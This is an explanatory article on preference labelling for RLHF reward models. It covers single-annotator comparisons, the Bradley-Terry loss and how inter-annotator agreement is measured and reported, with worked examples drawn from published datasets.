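# Inter-Annotator Agreement in Preference Labelling and the Risk of One Annotator per Comparison

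## What is a preference label, and how does it train a reward model?

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt a person preferred. That person, called an annotator, may be paid or a volunteer. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Inter-annotator agreement is how often two annotators make the same choice when shown the same pair of responses. Nobody can measure it for most pairs, because only one annotator saw each pair.

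Developers ask annotators to compare answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good poem or a kind tone, and because writing a good answer takes far more effort than picking the better of two. Lambert gives both reasons in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. He also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other, and that an annotator may well be choosing between two wrong answers.

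### One comparison from start to finish

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is an early paper that still gives one of the fullest public accounts of the process. It describes training models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he has a first date the next day and plans to cycle to the beach with the girl. One model's summary says that he is going on a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring. A second model's summary adds that this is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. The post (the prompt) and the two summaries (the responses) together make one comparison.

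Under the project's procedure, an annotator who receives this comparison first writes down what each summary seems to mean without having seen the post, which brings out ambiguities that someone who had read it would miss. The annotator then compares the summaries and marks on a nine-point scale how confident they are that one is better. If they mildly favour the second, the training step keeps only which summary they preferred, not how strongly. Lambert describes the same reduction in other early work, where developers converted annotators' answers on an eight-point scale to a binary signal.

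The label then becomes training data for a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model that could already summarise, adding a final layer that takes a post and a summary and gives the summary a single score. Training adjusts the model so that the summaries annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In the last stage, the developers train the policy, the model that writes the summaries, without any further input from annotators. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring output more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The reward model learned from rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the policy then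 trained on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model therefore applies whatever it learned from its annotators to prompts they never judged.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

To get from choices to scores, developers assume that the two are linked by a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, and A ≻ B means that an annotator prefers A to B. The score of response A on prompt x is r(x, A), and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability that the annotator picks A depends only on the reward margin, which is A's score minus B's. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the annotator picks A, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%.

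Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising this loss:

L(θ) = −(average over D) log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

The symbol θ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and r_θ for the scores it produces with them. D is the dataset of comparisons, y_w is the response the annotator chose (the winner), y_l is the other response (the loser), and log is the natural logarithm. The loss on a comparison is near zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and it grows as the loser's score rises relative to the winner's.

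Suppose an untrained reward model scores the fuller summary of the beach post, A, at 1.0 and the plainer one, B, at 1.5, but the annotator picks A. The margin for the chosen response is −0.5, so the model gave this choice a probability of σ(−0.5) = 0.378, and the loss is −log 0.378 = 0.974. Gradient descent raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.378 = 0.622. With a step size of 0.1, and assuming the two scores can be adjusted directly, A rises to 1.062 and B falls to 1.438. The probability of the annotator's choice is now 0.407 and the loss is 0.898. In a real reward model, the step changes the parameters, so the scores of many other summaries shift a little too.

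If the annotator had picked B, the update would have gone in the opposite direction and been smaller, in proportion to 0.378, because the model already scored B higher. A label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that confirms them, whether the contradicting label corrects an error or is a misclick.

If many people had judged this one pair, the loss would be lowest where the predicted probability equals the share of them who chose A. (Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the general condition, for any number of responses, in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.) A 70% share corresponds to a margin of 0.85. With a single label, the observed share is either 0% or 100%. No finite margin matches that, so widening the margin in favour of the chosen response always lowers the loss on that comparison. Training on single labels therefore relies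 on other comparisons to limit the margin, as repeated labels on the same comparison would otherwise do. The same parameters have to score thousands of other pairs, and where similar pairs carry opposite labels, their effects on the margin partly cancel. Stiennon and colleagues also limited training to one pass over the data.

InstructGPT's data also depended on individual annotators because one person supplied many comparisons for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked each annotator to rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate items, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaged the loss over them.

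Small differences in score can become large differences in behaviour at the policy stage. The reward that Stiennon and colleagues gave their policy was

R(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability for the model before this stage, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. The policy that maximises this reward multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). In their main runs β was 0.05. At that setting a reward margin of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by e², or about 7.4. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but Halpern and colleagues draw the same lesson from the formula: optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

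### No term for the annotator

Each entry in D holds a prompt, a winner and a loser. The loss has no term for the annotator, so it treats two annotators with opposite tastes as one annotator who sometimes wavers. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumptions that the reward model estimates the probability that a randomly drawn member of some population prefers A, that annotators are interchangeable, and that conflict between them is noise around a common answer. Under these assumptions, a single label is one draw from the population, taken from whichever annotator was working at the time.

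Often the information could not be restored later. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), an outside analyst typically finds prompts, responses, labels and often timestamps in such datasets, but annotator identities only sometimes.

### How many people judge each comparison

Collecting one label per comparison was a deliberate choice from the start. Stiennon and colleagues knew that combining three labels gave more reliable results, but they usually collected one "in order to maximize label throughput". To compare annotators with each other, they kept a shared pool that made up 10–20% of each annotator's questions. Ouyang and colleagues list single labelling among the limitations of InstructGPT, where most comparisons had a label from only one contractor "for cost reasons". They add that repeated labels could have helped to identify where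 contractors disagree, and so where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them.

Cost only partly explains why much of the newer data has one annotator per comparison. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses 106,000 of these comparisons as a test set, and in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 20,160 votes about AI-built websites, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Because the person who votes also wrote the prompt, a second annotator would be judging an answer to somebody else's question. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes the same arrangement in two research datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Lambert observes that this arrangement is hard to avoid in long conversations, because the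 chat has to continue from the chosen answer in real time.

Some recent datasets do collect several labels per comparison. For Community Alignment, a dataset built at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had at least ten people judge the responses to each of 2,582 prompts (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They call it the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) had already analysed two others: MultiPref, with four annotations per pair, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, with three to five. In Community Alignment, annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn themselves. Conversations ran for two to four turns, so at least half of the turns presumably have only one person's label.

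For its next release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA again used several annotators, requiring three to five per comparison. It kept the three whose answers were closest together and discarded comparisons where even those three were far apart. The published preference is the rounded average of the three answers, so much of the disagreement is gone before training begins.

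| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Human labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (OpenAI, 2020) | 64,832 comparisons | paid contractors | usually 1 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | about 33,000 prompts | about 40 | mostly 1 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | 1 |
| MultiPref (2024) | 10,461 comparisons | 227 | 4 |
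| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA, 2025) | 40,476 comparisons | over 6,400 | 3–5, of which 3 kept |
| Community Alignment (Meta, 2025) | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Arena website votes (2026) | 20,160 comparisons | site visitors | 1 |

Other developers use language models for much of the labelling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a language model as the judge throughout, partly to cut annotation costs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs. People verified a small core, and language models, guided by those human labels, labelled most of the pairs. The reward models still train only on the Bradley-Terry loss.

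Current practice at the leading companies is harder to establish. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Indirect evidence suggests that researchers still regard one label per comparison as the norm. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward-model training, randomly drew one of MultiPref's four annotations for each comparison in its training set, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

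### Label error and persistent disagreement

A slide in Lambert's *Lecture 8* compares two answers about the capital of France. The first is the single word "Paris". The second adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. Consider two hypothetical annotators, Maria and Tom. Maria wants only the answer, so she picks the short one. Tom likes some context, so he picks the long one. If they were asked again next week, each would make the same choice. This is persistent disagreement, a difference between annotators that remains when each is asked again.

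At the end of a long shift, Maria might stop reading closely and choose the long answer, though she would pick the short one next week. This is label error, meaning a choice the same annotator would not reliably repeat. It can come from inattention, a hard comparison or indifference between the two responses.

Label error is easy to observe when researchers look for it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the differences between the responses were subtle. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports less direct evidence from PRISM, where people scored responses out of 100. The median annotator gave scores at least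 15 points apart in more than half of the closely similar cases they had rated. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the responses, since the cases were not identical.

The training file records Tom's considered choice and Maria's slip identically, as a long answer beating a short one. A developer would have to ask Maria again to tell the two apart, and would have to have both annotators judge the same pair to see that they differ. Single-labelled data contains neither repeat judgements nor pairs judged by two people.

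## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Developers measure agreement on an overlap set, which contains comparisons that they give to several annotators. Not every dataset has one. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read responses while choosing between them, collected new labels for items from an existing preference dataset. The team could not compare agreement among its annotators with agreement among the original ones, because only one person had originally judged each item.

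### The agreement rate

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate. If two people judge the same 100 comparisons and choose the same response in 70 of them, their agreement rate is 70%.

With more than two annotators, the usual method counts pairs of people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the probability that two different, randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question. If three people vote A, A and B, they form three pairs, of which only one agrees, so agreement on that question is 1/3. In general, if r annotators judge comparison i and r_ik of them choose option k, agreement on that comparison is

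P_i = Σ_k r_ik(r_ik − 1) / [r(r − 1)]

and the agreement rate, p_o, is the average of P_i over the overlap set.

The pairwise agreement rate differs from the share of unanimous comparisons, which is always lower unless everyone agrees on everything. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They split two to one on the other 42.2%, which contribute 1/3 each because only one of the three possible pairings of experts agrees. This gives 0.578 + 0.422/3 = 0.72, close to the reported agreement rate of 71.4%.

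### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who toss coins instead of reading will agree on about half of all comparisons, so 70% is less impressive than it looks. Chance-corrected statistics rescale the agreement rate so that random choices score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement that random choices with the same overall frequencies would produce. Cohen's kappa, which suits two annotators who have judged the same comparisons, takes those frequencies from each person separately:

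p_e = Σ_k p_1k × p_2k

where p_1k and p_2k are the shares of their choices that the two annotators gave to option k.

For the same agreement rate of 70%, kappa varies with how often the annotators choose each answer. If each annotator in the example chose A in half of the 100 comparisons, then p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. If both chose A 80% of the time, then p_e = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.02 / 0.32 = 0.06. If the interface had a tie button and each annotator gave 40% of their answers to A, 40% to B and 20% to a tie, then p_e = 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, and kappa is 0.34 / 0.64 = 0.53.

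A score as low as 0.06 can be appropriate for 70% agreement. If A is whichever response appears first on the screen, two people who click on the first response 80% of the time without reading anything will agree on 68% of comparisons, so 70% agreement is hardly evidence that anyone read the responses.

When there are two options and annotators choose each half the time, p_e is 0.5 and the formula reduces to

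κ = 2p_o − 1

Preference data usually comes close to an even split between the two options. If the software randomises which response appears first, the better response is equally likely to be in either position, so the choices even out unless annotators favour one position. Lv and colleagues' figures fit an even split exactly: 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428, the kappa they report. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators agreed on 72.1% of their picks, which would give a kappa of 0.442 with an even split, but the reported kappa is 0.421. A split of about 60 to 40 would account for the difference.

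However, how balanced the labels are depends on what they stand for. Suppose two annotators each prefer the stronger of two models in 80% of comparisons, and agree with each other on 70 comparisons out of 100. If the analyst randomizes the order of the responses and records each choice as "first" or "second", kappa is about 0.40. If the analyst instead records the name of the winning model, kappa is 0.06. The higher figure measures agreement beyond what random choices would produce, and the lower one measures agreement beyond what would be expected from both annotators usually preferring the same model. Both are legitimate, but readers can't tell which one a report gives unless it also states how the choices were coded.

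### More annotators and missing labels

Cohen's kappa handles only two people. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per comparison, and the labels may come from different people each time. It uses the same formula for κ, with p_o averaged over pairs of annotators and chance agreement calculated from pooled frequencies:

p_e = Σ_k π_k²

where π_k is the share of all labels that went to option k. Because of this pooling, Fleiss' kappa does not quite reduce to Cohen's when there are two annotators. If one person chooses A 80% of the time and the other 50%, and they agree on 70 comparisons of 100, Cohen's kappa is 0.40 and Fleiss' is 0.34. Cohen's version takes the difference in habits as given when it sets the baseline, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises the result.

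Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed share of disagreeing pairs of labels, and D_e is the share expected if all the labels were shuffled at random across the overlap set. In the evenly split example there are 200 labels, 100 for each option, so D_e = 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199) = 0.5025 and alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.5025 = 0.403. The difference from Fleiss' kappa shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

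Alpha excludes comparisons with only one label but can use any with two or more, whereas Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every comparison. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) tested both on simulated data. When half of the labels were deleted at random, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value in all three scenarios. Fleiss' kappa, which had to discard every item with a missing label, was off by 24–26%. Overlap sets in preference labelling often have gaps because annotators skip items or leave the project, so alpha is generally the safer choice.

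Alpha also depends on how the labels are coded. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) shuffled the order of responses separately for each annotator, so they recorded each choice by the model that wrote the preferred response. With six models and the option of a tie, there were seven possible codes, and random codes match less often when there are more of them. The five annotators reached an alpha of 0.47. When the team scored the same annotators against one another on a scale of A, tie and B, with half credit when one chose a tie and the other picked a response, the average chance-corrected score was 0.34. The difference in coding probably explains much of that gap.

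### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

Kappa can be close to zero despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Almost all the trials randomised individuals, and kappa was 0.04 even though the evaluators agreed 84% of the time. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements. Given how often each annotator chose each answer, they would be expected to agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was −0.01.

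Gwet's AC1 avoids the collapse by defining chance agreement differently. With K options,

p_e = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ_k π_k(1 − π_k)

For two options this is 2π(1 − π), which is 0.5 when choices are balanced and falls as they become lopsided. AC1 assumes that annotators who nearly always give the same answer are seldom guessing. In the example with 80% of choices going to A, p_e drops to 0.32 and AC1 is 0.38 / 0.68 = 0.56, compared with a kappa of 0.06. For the clinical trials AC1 was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues conclude that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

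That advice is doubtful for preference labels. The two imaginary annotators who read nothing and click on the first response 80% of the time agree on 68% of comparisons, which gives an AC1 of 0.53 and a kappa of 0. *PairPref* similarly points out that, in its own figures, agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions. In the 80% example, at least one annotator chose B in 35 comparisons, but both did in only 5.

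AC1 is more useful for side questions with a rare answer. When *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* asked annotators a yes-or-no question about completeness, they said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85, and both correspond to a raw agreement rate of about 88%. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values cannot be compared with kappa values, so cut-offs written for kappa do not apply to AC1.

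| Statistic | Suited to | Even split | 80% choose A | 40% A, 40% B, 20% tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | any number of annotators, no chance correction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | two annotators; graded answers if weighted | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Fleiss' kappa | many annotators, same number of labels each time | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | many annotators, missing labels, graded answers | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
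| Gwet's AC1 | many annotators, one dominant answer | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

### Graded answers

Many interfaces ask how much better a response is. If one annotator answers "A is slightly better" and another "A is much better", the plain statistics count a full disagreement, the same as if they had preferred opposite responses. Weighted kappa makes the penalty depend on the distance between the answers:

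κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

Here o_ij is the share of comparisons on which the first annotator gave answer i and the second gave answer j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. Linear weighting sets w_ij to the number of steps between the answers. Quadratic weighting squares that number, so a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper on NVIDIA's dataset of that name, used quadratic weights because a disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 should count far more than one between 0 and 1. Krippendorff's alpha can use squared distances in the same way.

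Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comparisons with four possible answers: A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B much better. Each annotator uses each answer 25 times. They give identical answers in 70 comparisons and are one step apart in the other 30, with 10 at each of the three boundaries between adjacent answers. Unweighted kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. Linear weighting raises it to 0.76 and quadratic weighting to 0.88. If the analyst keeps only the preferred response, as most training pipelines do, the annotators agree on 90 comparisons and kappa is 0.80.

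Quadratic weighting penalises a disagreement between "slightly A" and "slightly B" the same as one between "slightly A" and "much A", because both are one step apart on this kind of scale. Only the first disagreement, however, changes which response the reward model learns to favour. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when a fair number of labels are reversed, so assessing the labels a reward model will train on also requires the agreement rate on the preferred response.

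The choice of weights changes real results by similar amounts. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven proposed mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one step on two. Kappa was 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

Filtering changes the agreement figure even further. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA collected up to five annotations per response and kept the three that agreed most. This filtering and extra rounds of review raised the quadratic kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. *Diverging Preferences* reports 0.389 after restoring the high-disagreement samples and using the differences between the scores of two responses. The 0.706 describes the cleaned data, so it doesn't show how often two annotators agree when they first read a pair.

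### Ties and weak preferences

Much of the disagreement between annotators is about whether either option is better. Among Casu and colleagues' annotators, 63% of disagreements were cases where one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68.

Dropping ties therefore raises measured agreement substantially. In the example with 40% A, 40% B and 20% ties, suppose that out of 100 comparisons the annotators make the same pick in 60, make opposite picks in 10, and both call a tie in 10, while in the other 20 only one of them calls a tie. The agreement rate is 70%. If the analyst drops every comparison in which either annotator called a tie, 70 remain, and the annotators agree on 60 of them, or 86%. Kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.71, although the annotators' answers are unchanged. As a compromise, the analyst can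 keep all 100 comparisons and give half credit when only one annotator calls a tie, for a weighted kappa of 0.58.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports agreement with and without ties for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers. For the first part of each question, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. Random choices would agree 33% and 50% of the time. Correcting for chance gives about 0.45 and 0.62, so agreement is still higher when ties are left out.

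The two versions are easy to confuse. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of only 0.478 for agreement between human judges on MT-Bench, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since 82.7% agreement on two balanced options corresponds to an alpha of about 0.65. More likely, the accuracy excludes ties and the alpha includes them. The original MT-Bench paper's figures with ties, averaged over both parts of the questions, correspond to a chance-corrected value of about 0.475.

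Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calls dropping ties a best-case analysis and finds that ties concentrate among closely matched models, so dropping them disproportionately removes the hard comparisons. Ties can also reflect a judge's habits. The six language models that Casu and colleagues tested as judges rated the two answers equal in 22% to 42% of the same pairs, so dropping ties would remove far more of one judge's verdicts than of another's.

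Weak preferences raise the same problem. In the four-answer example, the annotators agree on the better response in 90% of comparisons. If the analyst keeps only the comparisons that both annotators marked "much better", 40 remain, and agreement is 100%. The effect can be smaller in real data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held out one annotator at a time from HelpSteer3 and checked whether that person agreed with the others. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher where the others' preference was strong than where it was weak. But HelpSteer3 already excluded the annotations that disagreed most with the rest, which may have reduced the difference.

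### Agreement with whom?

Papers use "agreement" for at least four quantities, and 70% means something different in each.

All the examples so far use agreement between two annotators. Agreement with the majority label is higher, partly because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. Suppose three people judge every comparison and any two of them agree 70% of the time. Then all three agree on 55% of comparisons and split two to one on 45%. In a split, two of the three match the majority, so the average annotator matches it 0.55 + 0.45 × 2/3 = 85% of the time. On MT-Bench, agreement calculated from the same votes was 81% between two people and 90% between a person and the majority, excluding ties. An analyst can remove the effect of an annotator's own vote by comparing each annotator with only the other two, counting half an agreement when those two disagree. In the three-person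 example, this brings the figure back to exactly 70%.

This problem affects Lv and colleagues' claim that their experts' 71.4% agreement is a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. They test their model against majority labels, which individual experts match about 86% of the time. Each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so 86% is not a fair target either, but a model that predicts the majority well could exceed 71.4%. The model's score of 65.7% is therefore probably further below the limit than the paper suggests.

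Agreement with a researcher measures whether annotators apply the researcher's intended standard. It also tends to exceed agreement between annotators, because only one of the two people can depart from that standard. If two annotators each match the researcher 82% of the time, and their departures are independent, they match each other only 0.82² + 0.18² = 70% of the time. Two annotators who share a habit that the researcher lacks could instead agree more with each other than with the researcher. *Tracing How Annotators Think* compares its annotators' 59% agreement with the existing labels to the 63% agreement that the original developers measured between themselves and their own annotators. These are different quantities, so the four-point gap is little evidence of which group of annotators was more consistent.

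Measuring intra-rater reliability, which is an annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers, requires repeat questions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) included five repeat questions and reported self-agreement separately from agreement between annotators. Self-agreement is most informative when compared with agreement between annotators. If annotators repeat their own choices 70% of the time and match each other 70% of the time, label error could account for all the disagreement between them. If they repeat their own choices 95% of the time but still match each other only 70% of the time, most of the disagreement must come from persistent differences between annotators.

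### How large must the overlap set be?

An agreement rate from an overlap set is an estimate, and its 95% margin of error for two annotators is approximately

±1.96 × √[p_o(1 − p_o) / n]

where n is the number of comparisons. At 70% agreement, 100 comparisons give a margin of ±9 points, 400 give ±4.5, and ±2 takes about 2,000. Because kappa is 2p_o − 1 when choices are balanced, its margin is twice as wide: 400 comparisons put a kappa of 0.40 somewhere between about 0.31 and 0.49. Detecting a change between two overlap sets is harder still. With 400 comparisons in each, a rise from 70% to 74% lies well within the error of ±6 points on the difference.

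A third label on each comparison narrows the margin of error, but by less than the number of pairs implies. Three annotators form three pairs per comparison, so 400 comparisons yield 1,200 pairs. Treating these as independent would give a margin of ±2.6 points, but pairs from the same comparison share labels, and the correct margin is about ±3.3. The bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole comparisons with all their labels. Zapf and colleagues found that the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa gives intervals that are too narrow, and they recommend the bootstrap for both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Lv and colleagues' bootstrap interval, from 5,651 comparisons, runs from 0.412 to 0.444.

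All these margins assume that the comparisons are independent, an assumption that fails when many of them share a prompt. Casu and colleagues used 120 pairs from only 20 prompts and resampled by prompt when they estimated the error of their judges' scores. If 400 comparisons come from 100 prompts, four from each, and agreement has a correlation of 0.2 within a prompt, they give about the same precision as 250 independent comparisons, and the margin grows from ±4.5 to ±5.7 points.

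Labelling more comparisons also cannot make up for having too few annotators. An overlap set labelled by two annotators shows only how often those two agree, and a different pair might agree much more or less. One check is to recalculate agreement with each annotator left out in turn. When *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* did this, agreement on the preferred response ranged from 70.2% to 73.8%. Casu and colleagues had started with six annotators and excluded one whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the others. Excluding such an annotator raises the reported agreement whether that person was careless or had different tastes.

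## How often do annotators agree?

Two annotators choosing the better of two AI responses usually agree a little over 70% of the time, excluding ties. If choices are split evenly between the two options, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Published figures range from 38% to 95%, but the studies differ in how many options they offer, whose labels they compare and how they handle ties. Accounting for these differences removes much of the spread.

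### Early measurements at OpenAI and Anthropic

The lowest figures come from a task with four options. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked contractors to pick the most positive of four continuations of a story, or the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Five annotators answered 5% of the questions, and two of the paper's authors later answered 100 of these themselves. Two annotators made the same choice 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The two authors matched each other 62% and 61% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and annotators, but the detailed table in its appendix puts that at 44% and 38%.)

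Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time, so the annotators' kappa was (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.17 on sentiment and 0.28 on summaries. The authors' kappa was 0.49 and 0.48. With two evenly balanced options, the same kappas would mean agreement of 59% and 64% for the annotators and about 74% for the authors. The authors' 62% agreement with four options is therefore no worse than the 73% that OpenAI's researchers reached a year later with two.

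On summaries, the annotators agreed with each other more than they did with the researchers (46% against 38%). With margins of ±2 and ±5 points, the difference could be due to chance, but it could also come from a shared shortcut, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected. Annotators strongly preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the post, perhaps because copying is a quick sign that a summary is accurate. The model trained on their choices copied whole sentences 71% of the time. If the annotators did rely on this shortcut, some of their agreement came from a habit the researchers did not want.

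For the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their annotators, training them on comparisons that the researchers had already judged, explaining disagreements, and dismissing the weakest performers. Annotators then agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data and 73% in the main evaluations. On one subset that researchers had also judged, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). This gap could easily be chance. Across the whole training set, annotators and researchers agreed on an estimated 73% of comparisons.

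InstructGPT's prompts covered far more than summaries, but agreement hardly changed. The annotators who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who produced none of that data, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had screened only the first group, so screening does not guarantee higher agreement, although the two groups may have judged different comparisons.

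Anthropic reported that its crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, its dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and called this poor. The company had largely let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, and it selected them for the quality of their writing and conversations, not for agreement. OpenAI's summary annotators had to agree with its researchers to keep their jobs, which probably explains part of the difference in agreement.

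Measured agreement depends a lot on how ties are treated. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 comparisons from the same dataset, with two students per comparison and "no preference" as a third option. The two students gave the same answer in 59% of comparisons, only one had a preference in 22%, and they preferred opposite responses in 19%.

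These figures also give the agreement rate without ties. Every 100 comparisons produced 200 answers, and a fifth of those, 40, were "no preference". Of these, 22 came from comparisons where only one student had no preference, so the other 18 must come from 9 comparisons where both had none. That leaves 69 comparisons where both students picked a side, and they picked the same side in 50 of them, or about 72%. OpenAI's trained annotators agreed at the same rate, although the students had only an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions.

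### Datasets with several labels per comparison

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 allow a broader check because several people judged every item. Two crowdworkers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in a relevant field) judged each MultiPref comparison on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. According to *ResponseRank*, about 26% of the answers are ties.

HelpSteer2's annotators, about 1,000 people in the United States, rated responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities rather than stating a preference. Most of the responses were to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three were far apart. Agreement varied a great deal between qualities. *HelpSteer2* reports a first-round weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness but only 0.169 for coherence. Nearly every response was coherent, which tends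 to lower kappa.

*Diverging Preferences* analysed both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, it counted a one-point gap between a person's two helpfulness ratings as a slight preference and a gap of two or more points as a significant one. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, compared with 0.389 for the unfiltered HelpSteer2, as noted above. If annotators chose between two equally common options, these values would correspond to roughly 63% and 69% agreement, but the conversion is loose because the kappa is weighted.

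The same analysis classifies 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's as diverging. A comparison diverges if the annotators disagree about which response is better, unless every annotator called a tie or had only a slight preference. These percentages rise with the number of annotators, so they are not disagreement rates between two people. At a pairwise agreement rate of 70%, three people split on 45% of comparisons, and four would split on more than half if all comparisons were equally hard. MultiPref's larger share may be partly due to its fourth annotator. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses less often in MultiPref (11% of comparisons) than in HelpSteer2 (15%).

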